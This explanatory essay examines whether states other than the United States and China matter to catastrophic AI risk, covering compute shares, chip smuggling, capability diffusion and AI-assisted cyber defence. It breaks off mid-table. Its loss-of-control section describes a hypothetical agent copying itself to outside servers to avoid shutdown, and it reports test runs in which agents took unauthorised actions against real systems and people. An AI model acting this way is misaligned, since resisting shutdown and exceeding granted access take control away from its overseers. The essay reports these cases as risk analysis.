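# Whether states far from the AI frontier matter to catastrophic AI risk

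## The claim and its premises

General-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) systems are programs that learn from very large amounts of data and can do many kinds of work, such as writing software or answering questions about biology. Companies in the United States and China build most of the leading ones. Many researchers and officials fear that these systems could cause a catastrophe, meaning an event that kills very many people or disables whole societies for a long time. Some think only the United States and China matter to that danger, because no other state has the computing power, talent and capital to cause an AI catastrophe or to stop one. On that view, Russia, Iran, North Korea and most other states hardly matter. Others reply that the danger grows as dangerous abilities spread, regardless of who had them first.

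Two essays in *Foreign Affairs* set out the opposed views in 2023. In one, *The Path to AI Arms Control*, former US secretary of state Henry Kissinger and Harvard political scientist Graham Allison (2023) say that only the United States and China have the researchers, institutes and computing capacity to train the most sophisticated models. They say this gives the two governments a "narrow window of opportunity" to agree on limits. Their precedent is the Cold War, when Washington and Moscow found that they shared an interest in keeping nuclear weapons from everyone else. They wanted Joe Biden and Xi Jinping to meet almost immediately, because nuclear arms control took decades and AI was spreading too fast to wait that long.

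In *The AI Power Paradox* (2023), the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the AI company Inflection, argue that rules in some countries are of little use while others have none, because models are easy to copy and one malign model could wreak havoc. They conclude that governance "can have no gaps". Every country's effort on climate change adds to a total, they write, whereas the "lowest common denominator" decides the outcome in AI safety.

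Each pair concedes much of the other's case. Kissinger and Allison ask whether AI might let individuals or small groups make viruses that kill on a scale once possible only for great powers. They also expect the world to need a global order for AI in the long run, with an agency like the one that inspects nuclear sites. Bremmer and Suleyman call China and the United States the two players that matter most, and accept that the vast majority of countries have neither the money nor the know-how to compete for leadership. Both pairs agree on who leads but disagree about what happens once a leader has built something dangerous.

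The dispute continues. The United States and China agreed in May 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026), and by November they were planning an alert channel for serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). That same month, Vashistha objected that the rest of the world has little say in how AI is built, tested or governed (*America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, 2026).

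### Building a model and running one

The two pairs of authors have different stages in the life of an AI model in mind, and the stages differ enormously in cost.

A model is a network of small connected processing units, and a number called a weight sets the strength of each connection. During training, the model works through examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. This takes processing power, usually called "compute". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of US dollars. The first stage of training alone occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. Few countries have that many in one place. In May 2025, the United States had about 75 percent of the performance of the world's clusters of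 such chips and China had 15 percent, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power*.

Engineers call running a finished model "inference". When someone asks for a travel plan, for example, the model works out an answer from the weights it already has. Bremmer and Suleyman point out that inference takes far fewer chips than training, so a government that controls the supply of chips can do little to stop the spread of a model that already exists. However, Bengio and colleagues report that developers increasingly improve their systems by giving them more compute at the time of use, so that a model works through more steps before it answers. Getting the best results from a model therefore takes more hardware than just running it.

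Who can run a model depends on who has the weights. A developer that keeps them on its own servers can refuse requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. If the developer publishes them instead, anyone with suitable hardware can download the model, alter it and run it unobserved. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, and Bengio and colleagues add that its safeguards are easier to remove. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls managing the misuse of such models a shared international interest because the risks cross borders and persist once the weights are released.

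A model's capabilities can also spread without publication. Bremmer and Suleyman mention Meta's Llama-1, which leaked onto the internet within days of its debut in 2023. A developer without the weights can still copy some of a model's ability by distillation, which means training a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher". Distillation helps developers who are behind catch up, but it cannot by itself advance the frontier (the most capable systems of the day, and the developers who build them), because the teacher has to exist first.

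### The argument in four premises

The marginality claim is the sceptical view that states far from the frontier add little to catastrophic AI risk and can do little about it. Part of this view is widely held. *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (2025), a commentary in AI Frontiers, describes it as conventional wisdom that, for advanced AI, the policies of the United States "and perhaps China" matter above all else. The complete argument is harder to find in one place. Kissinger and Allison, for instance, assert its starting point but never say that other countries are harmless. The full argument is as follows.

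1. Only two states, the United States and China, can build the most capable AI systems.
2. Abilities that could cause a catastrophe stay with those systems for long enough to matter.
3. States that obtain such an ability later lack the other means to use it, or lack the will.
4. Loss of control, in which an AI system escapes its operators, can begin only at the frontier.

Therefore other states add little risk and deserve little governance effort.

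People usually argue about premise 1, but it proves very little on its own. A state can trail the leaders forever and still reach the fixed level of ability at which a model becomes useful for, say, making a weapon. A lead provides safety only if premise 2 also holds, and "long enough" has to be measured against something. It could mean the time defenders need to prepare, or the time two governments need to negotiate limits, which is probably longer.

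Premises 2 and 3 can partly substitute for each other. If a dangerous ability didn't spread until good defences existed everywhere, it would hardly matter what latecomers wanted to do with it. If it spreads within months, the claim depends entirely on latecomers lacking the means or the will to use it. A critic who wants to show that deliberate harm from other states is a serious danger therefore has to show both that the ability will arrive before the defences and that it will reach someone with the means and the will to use it.

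To support the conclusion, premise 3 has to cover non-state attackers as well as governments. It refers to states, and a case for it will naturally focus on what a government such as Iran's could do and would dare to do. But Bremmer and Suleyman worry about cybercriminals and lone attackers as well as state-sponsored ones. Fear of retaliation and other reasons for restraint may matter much less to a gang than to the government of the country where it operates.

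The argument's last step, from "add little risk" to "deserve little governance effort", also depends on the assumption that effort should be proportional to risk. None of the four premises supports this assumption, and it may well be false.

### Misuse, accident and loss of control

The premises bear differently on different kinds of danger.

Misuse is deliberate harm that people cause with AI's help. For example, a gang might use a model to find weak points in a hospital's software, then lock the hospital's computers and demand a ransom. A catastrophic case would be a model helping a terrorist group make a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Such safeguards are most effective while the developer still holds the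 weights.

An accident is unintended harm from an AI system, or from an operation that uses one, that the operators did not foresee or could not contain. For example, a military could send AI-written malware into an enemy's power grid, and the malware could spread to hospitals in twenty other countries. This category is wider than what Bengio and colleagues call a malfunction, in which a system fails to operate as its developer or user intended. It includes cases like this example, where the malware may have worked exactly as designed.

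Premise 3 is weaker for accidents, because a government can cause a catastrophe by mistake without having the will to cause one. For accidents, the premise therefore rests only on the government's lack of means.

Loss of control occurs when an AI system pursues aims its operators did not intend and they cannot stop it. For example, an AI agent, a system that acts on a computer with little supervision, might copy itself to outside servers and keep running after learning that its operators plan to shut it down. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026, on evidence from before December 2025, that the systems of the time lacked the abilities for this but were improving in relevant areas. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) cites a more worrying account from July 2026, in which the UK AI Security Institute,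 a government body that tests models, recorded nineteen cases of agents taking unauthorised action against real systems and people during ten test runs. These cases fall far short of loss of control, but this sort of behaviour could lead to it.

How people judge the marginality claim depends a good deal on which of these dangers they fear most. In *Can we govern AI before it's too late?*, a GZERO Media column on the essay, Bremmer says the real catastrophic threat is people using ever more available tools for "malicious or unintended purposes". For anyone who agrees, premises 2 and 3 determine whether the claim holds. Someone who mainly fears loss of control will look to premise 4, and could accept everything Bremmer says about the spread of misuse without changing their mind about which governments to work on.

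### Cause, prevention and effort

People on both sides tend to conflate three questions: who could cause a catastrophe, who could prevent one, and where extra effort would do the most good. The answers can differ. A government that downloads a dangerous model can misuse it but has no say over what the leading laboratories build next. A country that trains no large models may still have some influence over them if it makes something that every chip factory needs.

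In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, the analyst Anton Leicht calls it untenable to think that advanced economies outside the two leaders can exert much influence on frontier development. This resembles the marginality claim, but Leicht wants people who worry about AI safety to do more in those countries, on defences against misuse. Criminals will see these countries' rich populations as targets, and their governments have paid less attention to AI and may be slow to protect them. Leicht also thinks that an uneven spread of powerful AI could set off dormant conflicts and upset a shaky peace between the United States and China. A state could in that way contribute to a catastrophe without running a dangerous model itself.

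A small share of the risk can still matter, as some invented figures show. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe over some period is 10 percent, of which 9.5 percentage points come from the two leading states and 0.5 from everyone else. Everyone else's share is only a twentieth of the risk, but it is still a one-in-two-hundred chance of catastrophe. Now suppose the next million dollars spent on the leading states would lower their part by 0.01 points, because many people already work on the problem there, while the same sum spent on the other states would lower theirs by 0.02. The money would then do twice as much good where the risk is smaller. Work on the other states can never remove more than their 0.5 points, but that limit doesn't determine where the next million dollars should go.

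A state's share of the risk is awkward to define. Bengio and colleagues use "marginal risk" for what a model's release adds to the risk that existing models and other technologies already pose. The same measure makes sense for states. If thousands of groups can run an open-weight model, the risk North Korea adds by running it too depends on what it can do with the model that the other groups can't.

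"Other states" is also too broad a phrase. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) divides the world into "producer states", in practice the United States and China, and "dependent states", which are all the rest "to varying degrees". The dependent states differ in what they can build. Russia, Iran and North Korea are far from the frontier. They cannot now build anything close to the most capable systems, and the worry is that they will download, steal or rent what others have built. France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and India are mid-tier states, which can pay for large data centres and train their own models but do not lead. They might one day join the leaders, and they already have money and markets to bargain with.

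Schwab and colleagues instead define an "AI middle power" as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but has some influence over how companies deploy AI. Kenya and Nigeria qualify because of the rules they are drafting. A frontier developer, under this definition, is one that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), a threshold taken from Californian law. By outside estimates as of 30 July 2026, the French company Mistral and the Canadian company Cohere were both below this threshold.

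## How far behind the United States and China other states are

Premise 1 of the marginality claim is that only the United States and China can build the most capable AI systems. Nobody can measure that ability directly, so analysts compare countries on what it requires and what it produces. The requirements are compute, measured as a share of the world's total; researchers, counted by where they trained or where they work; and money, which usually means private investment. The output is usually measured by how many notable models a country's developers release. Every other state is behind on all four measures, but how close China is to the United States depends on the measure.

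### Who has the chips

Companies package almost all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so customs records show much about where the chips go. The research group Epoch AI combined such records with estimates of China's own production. According to its *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the AI compute added since 2022 was in the United States by October 2026, and about 10 percent was in China. That leaves about 18 percent for the rest of the world, nearly twice China's share, although American companies own some of that compute.

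The American share of the world's AI computing power is rising. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the estimate, puts it at 78 percent for the first half of 2026. According to the same report, China has about 18 percent of the world's AI chips but only about 10 percent of their performance, because it relies on weaker chips and export controls keep the best ones out.

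Other counts give different numbers.

| Basis of the count | Period | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where new chips ended up | Since 2022 | 72% | about 10% |
| Where large clusters stood | May 2025 | about 75% | 15% |
| Which companies owned the chips | End of 2025 | over 70% (five companies) | just over 5% |

The cluster count, also from Epoch AI, covers only large installations and draws on the dataset of 500 machines behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Part of the difference between 15 and 10 percent is probably due to timing, because the United States has bought so much since May 2025. The rest may be due to coverage. The US Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese entries as lower bounds, since so little is public about China's computing infrastructure. But the dataset probably misses machines in other countries too, so 15 percent isn't necessarily a lower bound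 on China's share.

The ownership count in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) assigns chips to the owner's country, wherever they are located. If Microsoft puts chips in a data centre in Malaysia, they count as American. If a Chinese company rents chips abroad, China's share doesn't change. The count also left out chips smuggled into China, which Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) later put at roughly 3 percent of the world's stock. Adding them brings the Chinese share to about 8 percent, close to the customs figure.

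None of these counts measures who uses the compute, which probably matters most to someone training a model. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use. In April 2026, American rules still generally allowed Chinese customers to rent chips abroad, so China's developers could use more compute than China owned or hosted.

Even so, China is a long way behind the United States. Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips that would have the same total peak speed. It estimates that Google alone held about 5 million at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world's total. China had roughly 2 million, if Epoch's central estimate of smuggling is right. That figure may overstate China's compute, because chips made by the Chinese company Huawei may perform worse in practice than their rated speed suggests. Huawei's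 data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch expects Huawei to produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1 percent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips.

### Models, researchers and money

China is much closer to the United States in models than in chips, so the term "two AI superpowers" fits models much better. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the United States had forty notable models in 2024, China fifteen and Europe three. China thus had more than a third as many as the United States, with about a seventh of the compute.

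The model count is a rough measure. It is two years old, it counts all notable models equally, and it doesn't measure how many months the best Chinese models trail the best American ones.

China trains close to half of the world's top-tier AI researchers, but the Council on Foreign Relations says the United States attracts the most talented researchers. A Stanford University index cited by Fortune (2022) counted over 2,000 peer-reviewed AI papers from the United States in 2019, over 1,500 from China and fewer than 50 from Russia.

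Private companies supply most AI funding. American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, about 33 times what the US government put into nondefence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. Chinese companies have less revenue to reinvest. Epoch AI finds that the six leading ones earn about a tenth of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined AI revenue.

The cost of staying at the frontier has also risen quickly. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the hardware cost of leading machines had been doubling every year. The leading machine in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, had 200,000 AI chips and $7 billion worth of hardware. If that trend continued, a leading machine would cost more than $20 billion by the end of 2026. Quite a few governments could pay that once, but far fewer could keep paying twice as much each year, and some can't legally buy the chips.

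### Russia

Russia has its own AI developers but very few new chips. *消失的大国* ("The Vanished Great Power", 2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that the internet company Yandex and the bank Sber built the country's best AI supercomputers before sanctions tightened. They mostly used Nvidia A100 and V100 chips, which are older than the H100. The most powerful of these supercomputers, Yandex's Chervonenkis, no longer ranks among the world's top hundred.

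Replacements are hard to find. Russia's grey-market imports fell from thousands of servers in 2024 to dozens in 2026, according to IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race*, which cites the newspaper Novaya Gazeta. One reason may be that Nvidia can now use network delays to tell which country a chip is in, and block chips in Russia. Russia's own Baikal AI chips should arrive around 2029 or 2030. The Ukrainian news site 112.ua reports that Sber has obtained only 9,000 graphics processors, the usual kind of AI chip, since the invasion of Ukraine. The figure is second-hand and comes from the other side in the war, but it fits the other evidence. Even if all 9,000 were H100s, Google would have more than 500 times as much compute.

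Some banned hardware may still get through. Jamestown Foundation's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* describes a Russian server, unveiled in December 2025, that can take up to twenty of Nvidia's H200 chips, though its specification doesn't show how many H200s have reached Russia. Jamestown thinks smuggled hardware matters to Russia, but puts the country three to five years behind the leaders.

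Besides its problems with chips, Russia has too little utility capacity, so utilities are refusing to connect new data centres. In October 2026 Ukrainian drones hit Sber and Yandex sites that accounted for about 11 percent of the country's data centre capacity (The Moscow Times, *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes*, 2026). Most services are back, but full repairs could take six months.

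Russia has also lost skilled workers. To Vima, carrying a Wall Street Journal article, cites Russian officials who say at least 100,000 IT specialists left in 2022 and haven't come back. Anna Fedosova, who used to work in the industry, thinks 70 to 80 percent of Russia's most talented AI workers have gone. The most successful Russian high-tech businesses now operate abroad too, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). Its example is Nebius, a company in the Netherlands set up by Yandex's founder, which has a multi-billion-dollar deal to supply Microsoft with AI computing power.

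Russian companies still release models, and people use them. Sber unveiled GigaChat 4 in November 2026. The model can take in more than 2,000 pages of text at once, according to Chugueva (2026) in *Experts unlock next AI frontiers, from agentic trade to robot ballet*. Yandex's browser, which includes its AI assistant, has 71 million monthly users. These figures are weak evidence of how capable the models are, and some of the leading Russian ones are built on Chinese open-source models, according to To Vima.

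Russian businesses also use Chinese models directly. Customers of MTS Web Services, a large Russian cloud provider, used 400 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) from Chinese models in the first half of 2026, eleven times as many as in all of 2025. On Yandex's platform, the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek account for about a third of use. The Moscow Times' *Russian Businesses Turn to Chinese AI Models as Demand Surges* (2026) attributes the demand to the models' low cost and ability to run on Russian hardware.

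At a conference in September 2026, Yandex's director of AI development predicted that unequal access to computing power would leave Russia behind in AI. Others there agreed that Russia already trails the United States and China and that the gap will widen, according to BFM.ru's *неравный доступ к вычислительным мощностям спровоцирует отставание РФ в сфере ИИ* (2026).

Premise 1 holds for Russia. Russia relies on China, but this gives Beijing only limited control because it can't recall open-weight models.

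### Iran and North Korea

The main international comparisons contain very little on Iran or North Korea. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) profiles 47 countries and territories, including Russia but not Iran or North Korea. Epoch's ownership count has separate figures for the big American companies and for China, and groups most of the rest of the world under "Other".

A US rule of January 2025, since withdrawn, sorted countries into three tiers for access to AI chips and put China, Russia, Iran and North Korea in the most restricted one. SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry, called China the only meaningful country in that tier when it compared data centre capacity. This indirect evidence makes a large Iranian or North Korean data centre very unlikely, but it doesn't rule out a few thousand chips in a government building.

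These sources don't provide enough evidence to state either country's share of compute or its share on the other three measures, but a missing figure doesn't mean the share is zero.

### Mid-tier states

France, South Korea, India and the United Arab Emirates are in a very different position from Russia, because they can buy chips openly and have found people willing to pay for them. In its May 2025 data, Epoch AI listed these plans, among others:

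| Planned site | Power | Planned date | Rough size in H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jamnagar, India (Reliance Industries) | 1 gigawatt | 2027 | 1.1 million |
| France (for Mistral) | 1 gigawatt | 2028 | 1.3 million |
| South-west South Korea | 3 gigawatts | 2028 | 5 million |
| Abu Dhabi, United Arab Emirates | 5 gigawatts | 2030 | 20 million |

The Abu Dhabi site alone would have about as much compute as the whole world had at the end of 2025. Some of these plans are vague, and Epoch calls several of the conversions very rough. The world's total will also be far larger by 2030. Still, one such site would give a mid-tier state far more compute than Russia seems able to build.

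It is unclear whether hosting a large data centre would make a state an AI power, because the state could have enough chips to train a leading model but lack a developer that knows how to train one, or the right to decide how the chips are used. The Emirati company G42 will build the Abu Dhabi campus, but will operate it with American companies that are also expected to use it. Liu and Turobov distinguish between what a country's companies do and what happens on its soil, and warn that neither by itself gives the government control. For example, they recorded nine positions in the AI supply chain held by Swiss companies, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland.

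So premise 1 is fairly secure for now, and one could even say that only one state leads on chips. Whether it will stay true is less certain, because a mid-tier state with enough chips might attract the developers it lacks.

### Falling shares and growing amounts

These shares are of a total that is growing quickly, so a country's share can shrink even while its own compute grows. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Suppose a country starts with 1 percent of the total and doubles its own compute every year. After three years it has eight times as much, but the total has grown 36-fold, so its share has dropped to about 0.2 percent.

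Old figures are misleading for the same reason. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, the chip company Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of Google's TPU chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. That is about as much compute as all of China had at the end of 2025.

Share of compute is the right measure for premise 1 because developers are competing to build the best system in the world. A developer whose compute doubles while its rivals' more than triples will fall further behind. The absolute amount of compute matters more for reaching a fixed level of capability.

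### How many chips a small state could smuggle

A government that can't buy chips legally may still get smuggled ones. Most of the evidence on how many comes from China, and Epoch AI has estimated the number smuggled there in two ways. First, it added up the chips that indictments and journalists say disappeared from legitimate supply chains, then adjusted for false allegations and undiscovered cases. This gave a central estimate of about 530,000 H100-equivalents. Second, it multiplied the number of sellers on China's grey market by the amount each one handles, which gave about 700,000. Combining the two gave a central estimate of 660,000 through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

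The range is wide mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch assumes that between 10 and 80 percent of the diverted compute has been detected, with 25 percent as its central guess, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of the alleged diversions. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of chips. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed reportedly had tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it had imported. Most of the allegations haven't been proved in court. Other cases are far smaller, and one involves a college student with six chips. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit networks, found fifty shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia worth about $13.4 million in total.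 The average shipment was worth about $270,000, enough for about ten H100s at $25,000 each.

Trade statistics can reveal smuggling when the flow is large enough, but a few hundred chips would never show up in them. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports.

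If a small state wanted 10,000 H100s, about as many as in one case on Epoch AI's list, they would cost $250 million at the manufacturer's price. Smugglers might charge up to twice as much, so the bill could reach $500 million, which many governments could afford. The chips would amount to about 1.5 percent of the central estimate for China and 0.05 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025, too few for anyone to notice them missing from a global total.

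Investigators might notice the orders, though. A Chinese company's $120 million order was large enough to prompt Nvidia to inspect the site. China also has advantages that a small state would lack, including dozens of established sellers and no law against selling banned chips. Russia is probably a better guide to what a sanctioned state can obtain. If each server it imported in 2024 held eight chips, a common number, it obtained well over ten thousand chips that year. By 2026 it was importing only dozens of servers, which would have held a few hundred chips on the same assumption.

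A determined government therefore seems able to obtain a few thousand chips undetected, provided it splits its orders and suppliers don't become much stricter. Obtaining tens of thousands would be much riskier, and the hundreds of thousands in a leading machine seem out of reach. A government could also rent chips in another country through a front company, without smuggling anything. Epoch's estimate covers only hardware that physically entered China, so it can't be used to estimate how much compute a state could rent this way.

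## Leading the frontier versus reaching a fixed level of danger

A few thousand smuggled chips won't let a government build the world's best model. That is reassuring only about dangers that come from having the best system of the day, or from building something more capable than anyone has built before. Other dangers begin at a fixed level of capability, which frontier developers reach first and others reach later.

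One way to tell these two kinds of danger apart is to imagine that the world's best system suddenly improves while a hostile group's model stays the same. If the group was dangerous because it was ahead, it is now less dangerous, but if it wanted help making a known virus, its model is as useful as before.

### Toner's two targets

The AI policy researcher Helen Toner based an argument on this distinction in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She was responding to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who wanted to keep dangerous models away from terrorists indefinitely by tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights and building in safeguards. Toner agrees with them that AI could make massively harmful attacks much easier and that society isn't ready to prevent them, but she disagrees with making these measures indefinite.

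A policy with what Toner calls a frontier target deals only with the largest and most expensive systems. A policy with a fixed-capability target, such as stopping novices from hacking the US power grid, has to cover more developers every year, because a capability gets cheaper once someone has achieved it. Toner expects this second kind of policy to become steadily more invasive and less effective. So the same tool can suit one target and be useless for the other. Export controls can't stop someone from stacking eight chips in a basement, she writes, but they could limit how many developers can assemble the hundreds of thousands needed for a frontier model.

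Toner's alternative is to use the time before a capability spreads, which she calls an "adaptation buffer". The buffer begins when people can clearly foresee a dangerous capability, which can be before any model has it, and ends when the capability is widely available. She thought the buffer had already begun for the capability to help novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI had described its models as "on the cusp" of giving meaningful help. Better forecasting makes a buffer start earlier, and delaying model releases makes it end later.

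*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) urged governments to prepare society for advanced AI because its development and spread become harder to control as the number of developers grows. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) applies a similar idea to open-weight models and describes the present as a "narrow window" for preparing while threats are still fairly limited.

Toner acknowledges that adaptation could fail. She doesn't "particularly like our chances" if several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and geopolitical turmoil. A new technique could also make models that have already spread much better at hacking, which would leave almost no buffer. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) discusses such improvements, which are made outside the model itself, for example by combining it with sensitive biological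 data.

She also excludes AI takeover. People have long experience of adapting to the misuse of powerful tools, but no experience of adapting to machines more capable than themselves. Her argument therefore challenges premise 2 of the marginality claim, that dangerous abilities stay at the frontier for long enough to matter, but not premise 4, which concerns loss of control.

### Why leaders get there first and others follow

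Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain the falling cost with a simple model. A developer spends an amount of money *i* on training compute. The price of hardware determines how many operations *b* that money buys, and the quality of the algorithms determines what performance *p* those operations produce. Writing *h* for the hardware step and *a* for the algorithm step:

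*b = h(i)* and *p = a(b)*, so *p = a(h(i))*

Hardware and algorithms both improve over time. In the paper's examples, the number of operations AI chips performed per dollar doubled about every two years, and better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given accuracy in image recognition every nine months. Together, those rates would halve the cost of reaching that accuracy about every six and a half months.

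An improvement in either step lowers the cost of a given level of performance, so more developers can afford it. Pilz and his co-authors call this the access effect. The improvement also raises the performance developers can get from a given budget, which they call the performance effect. Leaders benefit from the performance effect too, so falling costs don't necessarily let others catch up.

In an invented example, a leading laboratory spends $1 billion on training, a company spends $10 million and a small group spends $100,000. Efficiency rises a hundredfold at each step. Dangerous capability X costs $100 billion at the start. Capability Y is more dangerous and always costs a hundred times as much as X, and Z costs a hundred times as much as Y.

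| Step | Cost of X | Leading laboratory | Company | Small group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 billion | none | none | none |
| 1 | $1 billion | X | none | none |
| 2 | $10 million | X, Y | X | none |
| 3 | $100,000 | X, Y, Z | X, Y | X |

The company never narrows the laboratory's lead, and the small group never narrows the company's, but all three have X by step 3. By then, the laboratory's lead no longer prevents the other two from having X.

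*What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, a shorter account by Heim and Pilz, calls the time before lower-resource groups can reproduce a capability the "critical period". This is similar to Toner's buffer, but hers begins when the danger becomes known. That could happen before the capability exists. It could also happen well afterward, since a developer that tests poorly may not notice what its model can do until the public has it.

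The model gives the order of events but not their dates. It rests on three simplifying assumptions, all of them false: budgets stay constant, everyone benefits equally from better efficiency, and everyone uses only models they trained themselves.

Leading developers have increased their spending much faster than others, which widens their lead. The laboratory reaches X sooner, but the company and the small group reach it when they would have anyway, so the critical period is longer because it starts earlier. Secret algorithms and custom chips delay the company and the small group, which lengthens the period by making it end later.

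Publishing or stealing a model's weights has the opposite effect. If the laboratory releases its model at step 1, the small group gets X two steps early without training anything. A state with few chips is therefore likely to first get a dangerous capability from published or stolen weights, much as Russian businesses now use Chinese models.

The leaders in AI may not always be the first to reach a dangerous capability. AlphaFold, which predicts the structures of proteins, took about a thousandth as much training compute as GPT-3, a language model from the same year. Pilz and colleagues warn that specialised biological tools like AlphaFold could help people develop bioweapons. Such a capability could first appear in a university laboratory with a modest budget.

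### Sorting the hard cases

The clearest case of a danger that depends on a fixed level of capability is a model helping a novice make a known pathogen. The pathogen doesn't become harder to make when someone trains a better model, so any model that can give enough help poses this danger, however far it is behind the frontier.

Toner puts attacks on a power grid in the same class, but the skill these attacks require depends on how well the operator has secured the grid. If operators everywhere kept improving their defences as fast as the frontier advanced, only an attacker with a model near the frontier could succeed. An operator still using twenty-year-old control software is vulnerable to attackers with much weaker models, so the same attack can require a frontier model in one country but not in another.

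A decisive military advantage is relative by definition. Pilz and colleagues note that in zero-sum competition a small lead can bring outsized rewards. Their examples are trading, law and entertainment, but the reasoning seems to apply to war too. Such a lead may not last. *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) argues that adversaries can copy the publicly released models that American military systems rely on, without breaching those systems.

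Military advantage also depends on the opponent, who may be far from the frontier. Russia doesn't need better models than America's to gain an advantage over a neighbour whose models are worse than its own. Such an advantage would rarely be catastrophic by itself, although a regional war could escalate.

Automated AI research is harder to classify. Matching a skilled AI researcher is a fixed level of capability that followers should eventually reach, but what they gain from it depends on how many copies of the model they can run and how good their existing systems are. Pilz and colleagues suggest that leaders could deploy more automated researchers, and more capable ones, and so improve their own efficiency further. A follower would speed up too, but from further behind and with fewer chips. Automated research would therefore help mainly the leaders pull away from everyone else. But faster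 research would also bring other dangerous capabilities sooner, and if the new methods leaked, those capabilities would become cheaper for everyone. Toner doubts that adaptation will succeed when AI advances this quickly.

The risk of AI takeover may not come only from frontier developers either. Pilz and colleagues consider the case where models become uncontrollable at some level of performance. Leading developers might recognise this and refuse to deploy such a model, but falling costs would allow more and more developers to build one.

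The same problem affects plans for a pause. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) calls for the United States to pause AI research and development and then seek an international deal, since getting the risk very low would probably take many years of slowdown. During those years, Pilz and colleagues' access effect would let more and more actors build what the leaders had agreed not to. A pause on research would slow this effect, because the leaders discover many of the better algorithms, but probably wouldn't stop it. An agreement between the United States and China would therefore have to include more countries the longer it needed to last.

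### Defending with stronger models

The main reply to Toner is that, although capabilities spread, the leaders will have a better model for defence by the time a hostile group has a dangerous one. In the table, the small group has X at step 3, but the laboratory has Z. If the reply is right, being behind the frontier does make an attacker less dangerous.

Toner thinks this is one way to use an adaptation buffer and can work "to some extent in some cases". Pilz and colleagues add that success depends on how far ahead the defender's model is, whether the technology favours attack or defence, and whether defenders can legally use AI on sensitive networks. They expect the defender's lead to be largest against individuals and smaller against well-funded authoritarian states, which could train models much closer to the frontier.

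Software is the most promising case for defenders. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, argues that they far outnumber attackers, have far more processors and control the software under attack. He wants developers to make their best cybersecurity models widely available, with monitoring for abuse.

The web browser Firefox shows how well this can go. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox’s security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 security flaws in the browser over two weeks. Mozilla, which develops Firefox, rated 14 of them as high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of the number of high-severity flaws it fixed in all of 2025. Mozilla can repair the code itself and send the update to users automatically, so one organisation's work protects nearly everyone who uses the browser.

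Anthropic began doing this on a larger scale in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model. The project's partners had verified at least 129,000 flaws by July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Anthropic also gives vetted security teams models with fewer safeguards. In one test of 50 cyber tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 completed 34 for a team with permission to simulate attacks, while its safeguards blocked all 50 for an ordinary user. This access gives defenders a head start until attackers have an equally capable model without safeguards.

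After a software flaw is found, someone has to check it, write a fix and release it, and then every organisation that uses the software has to install the fix. AI has sped up finding flaws far more than these later steps, as Anthropic's public figures for open-source software show.

| | May 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
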